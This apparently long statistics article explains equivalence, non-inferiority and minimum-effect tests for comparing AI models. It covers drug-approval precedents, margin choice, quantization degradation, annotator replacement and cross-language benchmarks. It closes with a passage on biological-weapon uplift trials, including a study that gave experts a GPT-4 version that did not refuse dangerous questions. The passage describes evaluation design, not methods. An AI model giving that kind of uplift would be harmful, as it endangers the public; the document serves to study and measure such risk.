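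This also reverses the burden of proof, because the developer now has to reject the null hypothesis that the prediction is wrong by 1 point or more, and no result on 500 questions could do that.

Serlin and Lapsley worked through a similar case with a single test instead of TOST. They predicted an average of 10, allowed a margin of half a standard deviation, and supposed that 32 observations had an average of 9.8 and a variance of 1.2. They concluded from their test that the fit was good enough. TOST leads to the same conclusion, with a p-value of about 0.04.

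### Generic drugs

Drug regulators needed equivalence tests. In the United States and Europe, they require proof of bioequivalence before approving most generic drugs, which means that about as much of the drug reaches the bloodstream as with the brand-name version. In a typical study, volunteers take both versions at different times, and researchers measure the drug's concentration in their blood.

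In *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987), Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explained why the usual analysis for deciding whether two drugs were equivalent was wrong. Analysts tested for zero difference at the 5% level, then estimated whether the study had at least 80% power to detect a difference as large as the margin. If it did and the difference was not significant, they declared the drugs equivalent.

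This "power approach" prevents tiny studies from showing equivalence, but it also penalizes precise ones. In Schuirmann's example, the margin is 20 units and the observed difference is 10. With a standard error of 6, an analyst using the power approach declares the drugs equivalent. With a standard error of 2, the same difference is statistically significant, so the analyst does not. Under TOST, only the more precise study shows equivalence.

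Similarly, an evaluator using the power approach who observed a 0.5-point difference between two AI models would declare them equivalent if the test had 4,000 questions but not if it had 50,000.

The power approach can also produce too many false claims of equivalence. Schuirmann calculated the chance of declaring two drugs equivalent when they differ by exactly the margin. For some levels of precision, the chance reached 6% in a study of about 12 people and almost 10% in one of about 42, and it approaches 20% as studies get larger. For very precise studies, the chance of a false claim falls almost to zero, but so does the chance of recognizing drugs as equivalent when they differ by only 60% of the margin. TOST keeps the chance of a false claim at or below 5% at every level of precision.

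TOST rarely shows equivalence when a study is imprecise. Hauck and Anderson proposed a more powerful test, whose p-value is the difference between TOST's two p-values instead of the larger one. Schuirmann showed that this test could declare equivalence even when the data are too imprecise to support it. If the two p-values are 0.44 and 0.40, the study has not ruled out a large loss or a large gain, yet Hauck and Anderson's p-value is 0.04, and it would be zero for two AI models that tied on 20 questions.

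At the time, regulators commonly allowed a difference of 20% in either direction, or a ratio between 0.80 and 1.20. Schuirmann noted that analysts often preferred to work with logarithms, because a few people tend to have very high blood levels of a drug. On a logarithmic scale, 0.80 is as far below 1 as 1.25 is above it, because 1/0.80 is 1.25, so limits of 0.80 and 1.20 are not symmetric. The FDA now requires the 90% interval for the ratio of the two drugs' geometric means (averages taken on the logarithmic scale) to lie between 80% and 125%.

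The whole interval has to fit, so the rule does not allow a generic drug to deliver 20% less than the original. Suppose the standard error is 0.05 on the logarithmic scale. A generic with an estimated ratio of 95% has an interval from about 87% to 103% and passes. One with an estimated ratio of 85% has an interval from about 78% to 92% and fails.

### The Bayesian region of practical equivalence

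Bayesian statisticians have a similar method. They start with a prior, a probability distribution for the difference before seeing the data, and update it with the results. They then check whether an interval containing the most credible values, usually 95% of the probability, lies inside a "region of practical equivalence" (ROPE), which serves as the margin.

A Bayesian analysis and an equivalence test lead to the same conclusion if the prior treats all differences as equally likely and both methods use a 90% interval. The Bayesian analyst can also report the probability that the difference is small enough to ignore, which a p-value cannot provide. For example, with an observed gain of 0.5 points on 2,000 questions, the probability that the true difference is within 2 points of zero is 93%.

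The verdicts can differ when the prior is informative. Suppose earlier comparisons suggest that true differences are centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1 point. With this prior, the same result on 2,000 questions gives a 95% interval from −1.1 to 1.6 points. That interval is inside the region, so the analyst declares the models equivalent, whereas TOST was inconclusive.

If the extra information is wrong for the models being compared, it can make a false finding of equivalence more likely. When the models truly differ by 2 points, this analysis will find them equivalent 22% of the time, compared with at most 5% for TOST. A Bayesian could answer that such pairs are rare, but a company's compressed model may not resemble the pairs used to set the prior. An evaluator who has to convince a sceptical reader is therefore better off with TOST, or with a ROPE analysis whose prior is nearly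 flat.

*Decisions About Equivalence*, from Bayesian Spectacles, found TOST and the ROPE method very conservative and recommended Bayes factors instead. In large samples, all three methods made almost perfect decisions when the true effect was in the middle of the equivalence range or far outside it. Bayes factors gave more balanced decisions when the effect was exactly at the edge of the range. But TOST is unbalanced there by design, to keep false claims of equivalence rare.

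In *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, Lindley (1998) objected to relying on significance tests at all. He argued that declaring two drugs equivalent is a decision, so the analyst should weigh the losses from each possible mistake, and he showed that this can give a seriously different answer from a significance test. Similarly, a company that could quickly restore its original AI model might accept weaker evidence of equivalence than one whose customers would have to keep using the replacement.

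## Where the margin comes from

The main objection to an equivalence test is that its result depends on a margin somebody chose. In the running example, a gain of 0.5 points on 2,000 questions was inconclusive with a margin of 2 points, but it would show equivalence with a margin of 2.5. An evaluator who wants to find equivalence can often do so by choosing a wide margin.

Evaluators can justify a margin in several ways, and these can lead to very different numbers for the same evaluation.

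### The cost of a wrong decision

The most direct way to set the margin is to work out how large a loss in accuracy would make adopting the new model a mistake. Suppose a company would save $0.002 per answer by replacing its model with a compressed version, and each additional wrong answer costs it $0.10 in customer support. Over a hundred answers, the company saves $0.20. If the compressed model is 2 percentage points less accurate, it gives two more wrong answers, which also cost $0.20, so the margin is 2 points.

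This margin suits only that company. For a customer who loses $1 per wrong answer, the break-even loss is 0.2 points, and a non-inferiority test with that margin needs a hundred times as many questions. Evaluators who publish results for many users rarely know these costs. For some scores, such as a rating of political bias, nobody can say what a point is worth.

### Regulators' rules and known effects

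A regulator can set one margin for everyone, as the FDA does for generic drugs, so that nobody can pick a convenient number. In most clinical trials, however, researchers have to choose the margin themselves. Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, note that under international guidelines from 1998 and 2000, the margin should be conservative, fixed in advance, and based on statistical reasoning and clinical judgement. A European draft guideline from 2025 keeps the same approach.

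AI evaluators have no comparable standard for setting the margin, and the one for generic drugs, with its lower limit of 80%, would suit them badly. If a baseline scored 98%, a model that kept 80% of that accuracy would score 78.4% and make almost eleven times as many errors.

Another method, also common in drug trials, is to require a new treatment to keep a certain share of an established treatment's benefit. Suppose the company's current model beat its predecessor by 4 points, and the company wants any cheaper replacement to keep at least half of that gain. The margin is then 2 points.

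But the gain of 4 points is an estimate. If it came from 500 questions, its 95% interval starts at 0.1 points, so a replacement that is 2 points worse than the baseline might also be worse than the old model. A cautious evaluator would set the margin at half the interval's lower end, or 0.05 points, and would need about 5 million questions to test it. If the estimate came from 2,000 questions, the lower end would be 2 points and the margin 1 point.

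### Variation among accepted baselines

When a score has no natural unit, an evaluator can base the margin on how much the models already in use differ from each other. *Relative Bias* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2025) does this to test whether chatbots are unusually biased or evasive on particular topics. Other language models rated each answer from 1 (neutral) to 10 (censored), and the margin was set at 2.81 times the standard deviation of the baseline models' average ratings. If those averages are normally distributed, 99.5% of them should fall within this margin of their mean. The table shows the results with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the rater.

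| Topic | Model tested | Its average | Baseline average | Difference | Margin | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | DeepSeek R1 | 7.01 | 2.60 | 4.41 | 0.22 | No |
| United States | DeepSeek R1 | 2.53 | 2.45 | 0.08 | 0.48 | Yes |
| Meta | Meta AI | 5.22 | 3.11 | 2.11 | 0.97 | No |

Arbabi and Kerschbaum label models that fail to show equivalence "potentially relatively biased", although that failure is not evidence of a difference. The label is fair here because both differences exceed the margin by enough to pass a minimum-effect test as well. The result for the United States is less secure, because with the margin from the China questions its p-value would have been 0.14, too high to show equivalence.

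The margin varied more than fourfold between topics on the same rating scale. It depends heavily on which baselines the evaluator includes. If seven baselines score 72% on a benchmark and an eighth scores 64%, Arbabi and Kerschbaum's formula gives a margin of about 8 points, but without the eighth model the margin would be zero. Arbabi and Kerschbaum acknowledge that their mostly Western baselines may have affected the results.

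The spread between baselines also includes sampling error. Suppose several baselines are equally accurate, but any two disagree on 20% of the questions. On 500 questions, chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, which would produce a margin of about 4 points. On 50,000 questions, the margin would be 0.4 points. The difference that users can tolerate does not depend on the length of the benchmark, so an evaluator should subtract the sampling error or measure the spread beforehand on a much larger set of questions.

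This method works best when people have good reason to accept the variation. For example, if a developer would release any of several models trained with different random seeds, a compressed model should also be acceptable if it differs from the original by less than those models differ from each other.

### Choosing the margin after seeing the results

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, compared two ways of calculating an adjustment to a model's internal activations that makes unsafe actions more or less common. After they had seen the results, a reviewer suggested a margin of 7 percentage points for the difference between the two methods' effects. All five intervals they tested were within that margin. They disclosed when the margin was introduced, called the analysis exploratory, and noted that nobody had independently established that a 7-point difference was negligible.

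Choosing the direction of a one-sided test after seeing the data doubles its false positive rate, but choosing an equivalence margin afterwards does not raise the rate, as long as the evaluator fixed the significance level in advance. Suppose that level is 5% and the true difference is 5 points. The claim that the difference is smaller than the margin is false only if the margin is 5 points or less. Any data that pass the equivalence test with such a margin would also pass with a margin of exactly 5 points, and that happens at most 5% of the time. The evaluator therefore makes a false claim at most 5% of the time, whichever margin they pick.

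The claim that the difference is too small to matter is harder to defend. In the PRISM experiments, one method's adjustment raised the rate of unsafe actions by 77 points in Qwen3.5-9B, so a 7-point difference between methods is fairly small there. In Ministral-3-8B, the same method raised the rate by only 6 points. With a 7-point margin and enough data, an adjustment that did nothing would count as equivalent to that method. A margin of half the known effect would have been about 3 points for that model.

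The finding also depended on how strictly Bonás and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Their original analysis corrected for 18 comparisons, and one of the five intervals extended to −7.01 points, just outside the margin. The exploratory analysis corrected for only five, which made the intervals narrower.

### A 5-point margin and three runs

An evaluator can also base a margin on what competing explanations predict. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested twelve models on puzzles that require keeping track of a long series of exact steps. They reported that asking the models to reason longer raised accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.2 points, and that the results were consistent with equivalence within 5 points.

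They ran each condition three times. They reported standard deviations instead of 95% bootstrap intervals because three results can be resampled in only ten different combinations, so the lower end of the interval is just the lowest result.

For GPT-4o, the average rose from 28.3% to 29.1%, with standard deviations of 1.8 and 1.7 points. A t-test that treats the runs as independent rules out a gain of 5 points or more (p ≈ 0.02). The smallest margin that would have passed this test is about 3.8 points.

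Guo and colleagues estimated that asking for longer reasoning would raise accuracy by more than 10 points if the models failed because they were biased toward short answers. Their own explanation, a limit in how the models process information, implied a gain of less than 2 points. Showing that the gain is below 5 points would contradict the first prediction but not confirm the second. The models attempted 5,000 puzzles in each condition, so a paired comparison of individual puzzles would have been more informative than three averages.

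### Reporting the smallest margin the data support

Instead of defending a margin, an evaluator can report the smallest one with which the equivalence test would have passed. For an observed difference d, this is

|d| + 1.645 × SE.

If the new model is ahead by 0.5 points, the smallest margin at which the equivalence test passes is 3.8 points with 500 questions, 2.1 with 2,000 and 0.8 with 50,000. Readers can compare that margin with the difference that matters to them.

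Ferrara (2026) used this inverted test in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* to study whether language models can detect changes to their own internal computation. Ferrara ran each model on the same benchmark questions with and without altering its activations, and asked it each time whether anything had changed. The models' answers separated the two cases with an AUC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing. From 11,216 paired trials, Ferrara concluded that any advantage over guessing was below 0.15 percentage points.

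Ferrara also trained a model to report such changes, and it scored close to 1.0, so the method can detect this ability when it exists.

However, the bound covers only the models' yes-or-no answers. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the same answer in every usable trial, so its AUC is exactly 0.5 with no variation. This probably helps make the overall bound so tight. The model's confidence in its answers did distinguish the two cases, with an AUC of 0.647.

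### What a decision-maker can do with the bound

Koobs and Koning argue that equivalence should not be a test at all and that researchers should report this kind of bound instead. They mainly discuss differences in one direction, such as a loss of accuracy. The evaluator finds the smallest margin with which a non-inferiority test would pass. With a gain of 0.5 points on 2,000 questions, this is −0.5 + 1.645, or 1.1 points. The guarantee is

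Pr(true loss < reported margin) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the significance level, fixed in advance. It holds whatever the true loss is. The reported margin is the upper end of a one-sided confidence interval, and Westlake made a similar proposal in 1976. Koobs and Koning's contribution is to show what the guarantee means for decisions.

Suppose the harm from a decision never falls as the model gets worse. The decision-maker calculates the harm that would result if the true loss equalled the reported margin. The actual harm can be greater only if the true loss exceeds the margin, which happens with probability at most α. This holds for any decision, including one made after seeing the data.

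If the company with the compressed model provides a million answers a month, a loss of 1.1 points would mean 11,000 more wrong answers. They would cost the company $1,100, which is less than the $2,000 it would save, so it can switch. The customer who loses $1 per wrong answer could lose $11,000 and should keep the original model. Both can use the same bound. If the evaluator had reported only that the loss was below 2 points, the second customer would have known only that the cost was below $20,000.

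Koobs and Koning show that a test with a fixed margin is enough when the consequences depend only on whether the loss exceeds that margin, as in a contract with a fixed penalty for losing more than 2 points of accuracy. They believe such cases are rare, since people would otherwise find it easier to choose a margin. In all other cases, they recommend that regulators stop requiring fixed margins.

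The company's costs rise steadily with each wrong answer, but its choice between two models depends only on whether the loss is below 2 points. A non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin therefore leads to the same choice as the bound.

Earlier statisticians objected that a margin calculated from the data cannot confirm anything. Campbell and Gustafson noted in 2021 that the test always passes with such a margin, by construction. Ng calculated in 2003 that if researchers repeated the experiment with the margin from the first run, the test would pass only half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that a method should be judged by how well it supports decisions, and that their guarantee is as rigorous as a test's error rate. Ng's calculation does not make the bound wrong, but it is a good reason not to reuse the bound as the margin for a second evaluation.

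A fixed margin still has the advantage of committing the developer. A developer who sets a margin of 2 points before the evaluation cannot easily call a bound of 3.8 points good enough afterwards. It is therefore best to both state the largest acceptable loss in advance and report the bound.

### Choosing the confidence level afterwards

The guarantee fails if someone chooses the significance level after seeing the results, for example by settling for 10% because the bound at 5% is too wide. Koobs and Koning solve this with e-values, which are measures of evidence that are never negative and average at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. An e-value of 20 counts as a rejection at level 1/20, or 5%.

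In the running example, a simple e-value is the probability density of the observed result if the models are equally accurate, divided by the density of the same result if the new model is worse by exactly the margin. For each significance level α, the evaluator reports the smallest margin for which the e-value is at least 1/α. The table shows both kinds of bound for a gain of 0.5 points on 2,000 questions.

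| Significance level | Bound on the loss, level fixed in advance | Bound on the loss, level chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 points | 1.7 points |
| 5% | 1.1 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 1.8 points | 2.6 points |

Under the new guarantee, the probability of a false bound, divided by the chosen level, averages at most 1. A false bound at the 1% level therefore counts five times as much as one at the 5% level. The flexibility in choosing the level makes each bound almost a point wider. Evaluators can also multiply e-values from independent evaluations to get a combined bound.

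### Losses that add up over successive versions

Even a well-chosen margin can allow a large loss if a developer compares each new version only with the one before it. Suppose the original model has an accuracy of 74%, and each of the next five versions is truly 1.5 points worse than the last:

| Version | True accuracy | Loss from previous version | Loss from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.5% | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
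| 2 | 71.0% | 1.5 points | 3.0 points |
| 3 | 69.5% | 1.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 4 | 68.0% | 1.5 points | 6.0 points |
| 5 | 66.5% | 1.5 points | 7.5 points |

If each of five successive versions scores 1.5 points below its predecessor, and the two disagree on 5% of 50,000 questions, the standard error of each comparison is 0.1 points. Each version will almost certainly pass a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin against its predecessor. All five results would be correct, but the fifth version would score 7.5 points below the original.

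The developer can avoid this by comparing every version with the same reference model. Version 2 is 3 points worse than the original, so it would almost certainly fail. If the questions stay the same, the developer needs only the original model's stored results, even if that model is no longer running. The developer could instead divide the 2 points between the five releases, but a margin of 0.4 points for each would require 25 times as many questions.

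A permanent reference can become too easy to match. If a later version gained 8 points over the original, its successors could lose all of that gain and still pass. The developer should therefore replace the reference whenever a test shows that a new version is better than it, but never when the new version has only been shown to be non-inferior.

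## Deciding whether a new version is better, worse or the same

A company with a new version of a model can adopt it or keep the old one. The evaluator should first work out which mistake would be worse, then choose the null hypothesis so that making that mistake means wrongly rejecting it, because the significance level limits only the risk of that kind of error.

### Has a faster version become less accurate?

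Companies use many methods to make models faster or cheaper to run. Some, such as quantization, change the model's calculations and may reduce its accuracy. Others, such as running the same model on different chips, are lossless in theory. Kübler and colleagues at Amazon developed their framework to detect whether either kind of change has made a model less accurate.

Even a lossless change can alter a model's answers, because computers round numbers as they calculate. With rounding, (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different chips or software may add the same numbers in a different order. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

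Kübler and colleagues ran Meta's Llama 3.1 8B twice on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks, with identical settings and no deliberate randomness. On 331 questions (1.3%), one run was right and the other wrong. The second run got 168 of these right and 163 wrong. Moving the model to different chips changed the result on 2.7% of the questions, again with no sign that accuracy fell.

Changed results are therefore poor evidence of damage. Dutta and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a change on 5% or more of the questions could be significant. Two 8-bit versions of Llama 8B exceed that threshold, but only one shows evidence of lower accuracy. That version, which used 8-bit numbers for the KV cache (the model's stored record of the text so far), lost 1,241 correct answers and gained 1,042. The other, which used 8-bit numbers for the model's weights and calculations, lost 1,095 and gained 1,106.

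### McNemar's test and the questions that don't count

McNemar's test uses only the questions on which the two versions disagree. If b is the number that only the original gets right and c the number that only the faster version gets right, Kübler and colleagues' exact one-sided p-value is

p = Pr(X ≥ b), where X ~ Binomial(b + c, ½).

A one-sided test for a loss is enough when the aim is only to warn about versions that have become worse. If a faster version gets 60 questions wrong that the baseline got right, and gets 40 right that the baseline got wrong, the one-sided p-value is 2.8%, half the two-sided value.

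Questions on which both versions agree have no effect on this p-value. A 60–40 split is a loss of 4 percentage points on 500 questions and 0.04 on 50,000, but the p-value is 2.8% in both cases because adding such questions shrinks the loss and its standard error by the same factor.

Evaluators can use this to save money. Kübler and colleagues ran the original Llama 8B ten times on the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, with some randomness in the model's answers. They removed the questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. This cut the benchmark almost in half but kept 89% of the disagreements between the original and the version with the 8-bit cache.

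Some scores can fall between right and wrong, such as an average over repeated answers. For these, Kübler and colleagues randomly swap the two versions' scores on each question and count how often the resulting average loss is at least as large as the observed one. Converting such scores to right or wrong discards information, and on one benchmark it raised the p-value for a 4-bit version of Llama 8B from 0.00001 to 0.04.

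### Combining several benchmarks

Kübler and colleagues combine results across benchmarks in three ways:

- **The pooled test** adds up the lost and gained questions and treats them as one large benchmark.
- **The max-drop test** finds the benchmark with the largest value of (b − c)/√(b + c), then simulates how often the largest value would be at least that high by luck.
- **Fisher's method** calculates a p-value for each benchmark and adds up their logarithms, so several moderately small p-values can be significant together.

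In the paper's simulations, the pooled test was the most powerful when scores dropped on every benchmark, and the max-drop test was the most powerful when they dropped on only one. Fisher's method was a compromise between the two.

They flag a version if any of the three p-values is below 5%. This could raise the false alarm rate to as much as 15%, although it was lower in their simulations. The rule flags a version of Llama 8B with 8-bit weights that the pooled test alone would miss. Its overall loss was 0.11 points, with a pooled p-value of 0.21, but the other two p-values were both about 0.01. The main reason was GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where it lost 17 questions and gained 4.

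The smallest loss that the pooled test detected was 0.29 points, for Llama 3.3 70B with an 8-bit cache. That version lost 453 of 20,282 questions and gained 395. The test could detect such a small loss because the two versions disagreed on only 4.2% of the questions, which gives a standard error of 0.14 points. The test would detect a true loss of 0.29 points about 64% of the time, and 80% power would require a true loss of about 0.36 points.

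Kübler and colleagues overstate their evidence when they say that a loss of this size can be "confidently attributed" to real degradation. The pooled p-value was 0.025 and Fisher's was 0.076. They compared 17 versions with their originals, and even if none had been worse, the chance of at least one pooled p-value this small would be roughly one in three.

### The same decision as a non-inferiority test

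If a company adopts every version that this degradation test does not flag, it is treating a lack of evidence that a version is worse as evidence that it is not. With a non-inferiority test, the company would assume that the loss is too large until the data show otherwise.

The table shows the results of both tests for six of the versions, with a margin of 1 point. The upper limit on the loss is the observed loss plus 1.645 standard errors, calculated from the published counts of lost and gained questions.

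| Version | Observed loss | Pooled p-value for a loss | Upper limit on the loss | Non-inferior within 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, different chips | −0.14 points | 0.92 | 0.03 points | Yes |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit weights and calculations | −0.04 | 0.60 | 0.26 | Yes |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit cache | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit weights and calculations | 0.61 | Below 0.001 | 0.84 | Yes |
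| Llama 8B, 8-bit cache | 0.79 | Below 0.001 | 1.10 | No |
| Llama 8B, 4-bit weights | 1.73 | Below 0.001 | 2.10 | No |

The two tests lead to different conclusions about both 70B versions. Each version is significantly worse than the original, but by less than 1 point, so a company that can tolerate that loss should adopt them. Kübler and colleagues note that a version can be useful despite some loss of accuracy.

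On a small benchmark, the tests can conflict in the opposite direction. On GPQA's 1,192 questions alone, the 4-bit version lost 49 correct answers and gained 42. The p-value for a loss is about 0.27, so the degradation test would not flag the version and the company would adopt it. The upper limit on the loss is 1.9 points, so the version would fail the non-inferiority test and the company would reject it.

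The next table shows how often a company would adopt a faster version under each test, assuming the two versions disagree on 10% of the questions.

| Questions | True loss | Adopted if no loss is detected | Adopted if non-inferior within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 points | 95% | 17% |
| 500 | 0.5 points | 90% | 10% |
| 500 | 2 points | 59% | 1% |
| 25,000 | 0 points | 95% | 100% |
| 25,000 | 0.5 points | 20% | 80% |
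| 25,000 | 2 points | 0% | 0% |

With 500 questions, a company using the degradation test would more often than not adopt a version that is 2 points worse, and its customers would be left with the worse model. A company using a non-inferiority test with so few questions would have to reject most of the good versions as well, so it has a reason to pay for more questions, whereas a company using the degradation test is more likely to get approval with fewer.

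The degradation test still works well for checking software that should not change accuracy at all, because a difference of zero is a realistic null hypothesis and an engineer who investigates every failure needs few false alarms. For example, the 4-bit version of Llama 70B scored 39 points below the original, and Kübler and colleagues traced the drop to a probable bug in the software running it. To test whether the outputs themselves are unchanged, an engineer could use the stricter point-prediction test that Gao and colleagues developed for endpoints.

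A non-inferiority test also needs the number of questions on which the versions agree. If the questions on which they disagree split 60–40, the upper limit on the loss is 7.3 points on a 500-question test but 0.07 points on a 50,000-question test. An evaluator who removes uninformative questions to save money must still count them when calculating the loss.

An overall result can also hide a large loss on one kind of question. Llama 8B with the 8-bit cache is non-inferior overall with a margin of 2 points, but it lost 2.0 points on mathematics, and the upper limit for that loss is about 3 points. A company whose customers need mathematics should also require the version to pass on the mathematics benchmark. It can run each test at the full 5% level, as in TOST, because the version must pass both. It should also compare every release with the same original, so that small losses don't add up.

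### Replacing human annotators with a model

Researchers often pay people to label data, for example to rate summaries or identify abusive messages. A language model can do this more cheaply, but many such tasks have no answer key. Researchers can then only check how well the model's labels agree with those of people, who also disagree with each other.

In 2025 Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed the alternative annotator test for this decision. The researcher leaves out one human annotator at a time and tests whether the model agrees with the remaining annotators at least as well as the omitted annotator does, within a margin. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the annotators. The margin is wider when the annotators are experts, whose labels cost more.

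This test requires the same people to label every item, which is often impractical. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, removed that requirement. Their test has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the labelled items, allowing repeats.
2. For each item, draw three human labels, then make a second panel by replacing one of them with the model's label.
3. Calculate the agreement within the human panels and within the mixed panels.
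4. Repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if the mixed panels' agreement plus the margin exceeds the human panels' agreement in at least 95% of the repetitions.

They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. With panels of three, the margin is

0.1 × (1 − human agreement).

If the human agreement is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so the model must keep the agreement above 0.56.

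This is a non-inferiority test. Omar and colleagues also created an equivalence version, which also requires that the model not raise agreement by more than the margin. They compared the two versions in simulations with 200 items, where they knew the true labels and could control how often each annotator was wrong. When the model was more accurate than the people, it passed the non-inferiority test in 98.4% of runs and the equivalence test in 3.0%.

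Their simulated annotators know the true label with some probability and otherwise guess. Suppose that people know it 60% of the time and the model 90%. The chance-corrected agreement between two annotators is the product of these probabilities, so it is 0.36 for two people and 0.54 for a person and the model. A panel of two people and the model has one pair of the first kind and two of the second, for an average of 0.48. Replacing a person with the model therefore raises agreement by 0.12, well beyond the margin of 0.064, so the model is non-inferior to a person but not equivalent.

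So both results are correct here. By the same calculation, the gain is beyond the margin in six of the ten settings where the model was better. In the other four, the gain is inside the margin, so the model and the people are equivalent, but 200 items are usually too few to show it. Even when the model and the people were equally accurate, the model passed the equivalence test only 36% of the time with 200 items and 52% with 300, with a slightly wider margin.

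The non-inferiority test suits a researcher who wants accurate labels for training a model, because labels better than a person's are welcome. A researcher studying why people disagree needs the equivalence test, because a model that is too consistent would hide the disagreement.

Omar and colleagues then applied the non-inferiority test to 18 models and 20 real datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best of up to five prompts. The second figure is probably too high, because trying several prompts gives a model more chances to pass by luck. One dataset, of small photographs, had an answer key. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the people on this dataset, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

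The margin is too wide when people barely agree. A model that labels at random agrees with nobody beyond chance, so replacing one member of a three-person panel with it reduces the panel's agreement to a third of its original value. If human agreement is 0.60, the loss is 0.40, ten times the margin of 0.04. If human agreement is only 0.10, the loss is 0.067 and the margin is 0.09, so the random model counts as non-inferior. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

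Omar and colleagues also tested whether models could replace annotators from particular groups. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when all 123 annotators were pooled, but only one passed in each of the 13 demographic groups separately. The other three failed among Latinx annotators, which the researchers interpret as misalignment with that group. That interpretation is too strong, because the models failed narrowly and failing a non-inferiority test does not show that a model is inferior.

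### Different and equivalent at the same time

Evaluators can also use these tests to compare one model's performance under two conditions. In *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on logic puzzles in English and Korean. For eight types of puzzle, such as Sudoku, the two versions differed only in language, with 2,400 puzzles in each. The comparison covers twelve of the models, because the other three solved hardly any puzzles in the benchmark.

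The gaps between the languages ranged from 2.7 points in favour of Korean to 5.0 in favour of English. All twelve models passed an equivalence test with a 10-point margin fixed in advance. On the three types that used the same underlying puzzles in both languages, four models had significant differences under McNemar's test, all of 4.8 points or less.

These results are compatible, since a real difference can be smaller than 10 points. Choi and colleagues did not correct the McNemar tests for multiple comparisons, but chance is unlikely to explain all four results. Twelve independent tests at the 5% level would produce four or more false positives about once in 450 attempts.

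The margin matters more here than the choice of test. Choi and colleagues adjusted their puzzles so that a reference model would score within 10 points of a target at each level of difficulty, and they also used 10 points as the margin. That margin is reasonable for showing that translation changes difficulty by less than the benchmark's tolerance.

A 10-point margin is a poor choice for selecting a model, because GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 would pass an equivalence test with that margin despite scoring 83.4% and 75.8% on the English puzzles. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 49.5% in English and 44.5% in Korean. If the puzzles are independent, the standard error of that 5-point gap is about 1.4 points, so the data support equivalence within a margin of about 7.4 points but not 5. A Korean company that could tolerate a loss of only 3 points should not use DeepSeek's English score as a guide to its Korean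 performance.

The equivalence also applies only to the translated puzzles. In another task, models had to decode a cipher that used Roman letters in English and the components of Korean syllables in Korean. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 74.3% of the English ciphers and 5.7% of the Korean ones.

### Does the new model beat the old one?

In *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2026) compare a new model with an old one by its win rate, the proportion of comparisons in which the new model does better. To declare the new model better, the developer has to reject the hypothesis that its win rate is 50% or less. The researchers note that wrongly declaring it better could cost a company revenue or annoy its customers.

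Bashari and colleagues also propose getting more power from a small benchmark by adding synthetic data, such as machine-generated questions. The evaluator runs the same one-sided test three times: on the real data at the 5% level, on the real and synthetic data together at 5%, and on the real data at a looser level such as 7%. The new model passes if the first test rejects the null, or if the second and third both do. The false positive rate cannot exceed 7%, however misleading the synthetic data are, because the model never passes unless the test on the real data rejects the null at that level. Bashari and colleagues describe the extra 2 percentage points as a risk accepted in exchange for a chance to benefit from the synthetic data.

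More power makes it easier to show that a gain exists, but a company may also need to know whether the gain is worth paying for. If the new model costs $0.002 more per answer and each additional right answer is worth $0.10, the company again breaks even at a gain of 2 points. A new model that is ahead by 1 point on 50,000 questions, with the running example's standard error of 0.2 points, easily passes a one-sided test against zero. But over a million answers, the company would pay an extra $2,000 for a benefit of about $1,000.

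A minimum-effect test with a 2-point margin prevents this mistake. It suits any decision where switching has a drawback, such as higher prices or the work of checking that existing software still runs with the new model. If the models cost the same and switching takes no work, any gain is worth having, so the one-sided test against zero is the right choice and needs far fewer questions. If the old model is about to be withdrawn, the company may need only a non-inferiority test.

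On a small benchmark, only large measured gains are significant, so a significant result can overstate the true gain. With 500 questions, the new model must be ahead by at least 3.3 points to pass a one-sided test. If its true advantage is 1 point, every result that passes will overstate the gain more than threefold. The minimum-effect test accounts for this uncertainty about the size of the gain.

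A minimum-effect test also offers some protection when a developer tries many candidates. Suppose ten new versions are each compared with the old model on 2,000 questions, and none is actually better or worse than the old model. The chance that at least one passes a one-sided test against zero can be as high as 40%. For a minimum-effect test with a 2-point margin, the chance is about 1 in 750.

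## Showing that a model gives no dangerous help

Uplift is how much access to a model improves people's performance at a task. Before releasing a model, a developer may want to show that it gives little or no uplift to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Researchers test this by randomly assigning people to use either a model and the internet or only the internet, then comparing how well the two groups do.

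The null hypothesis in these trials has usually been that the model does not help. That makes sense for a researcher looking for danger, but a developer hoping for a reassuring result benefits from failing to reject it. A small trial will often fail to reject it even if the model helps a lot.

### OpenAI's study of 100 people

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the experts in that half had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone answered written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. Graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which had involved GPT-4.

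Accuracy with GPT-4 was 0.88 points higher among experts and 0.25 points higher among students. OpenAI reported that neither difference was statistically significant and that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

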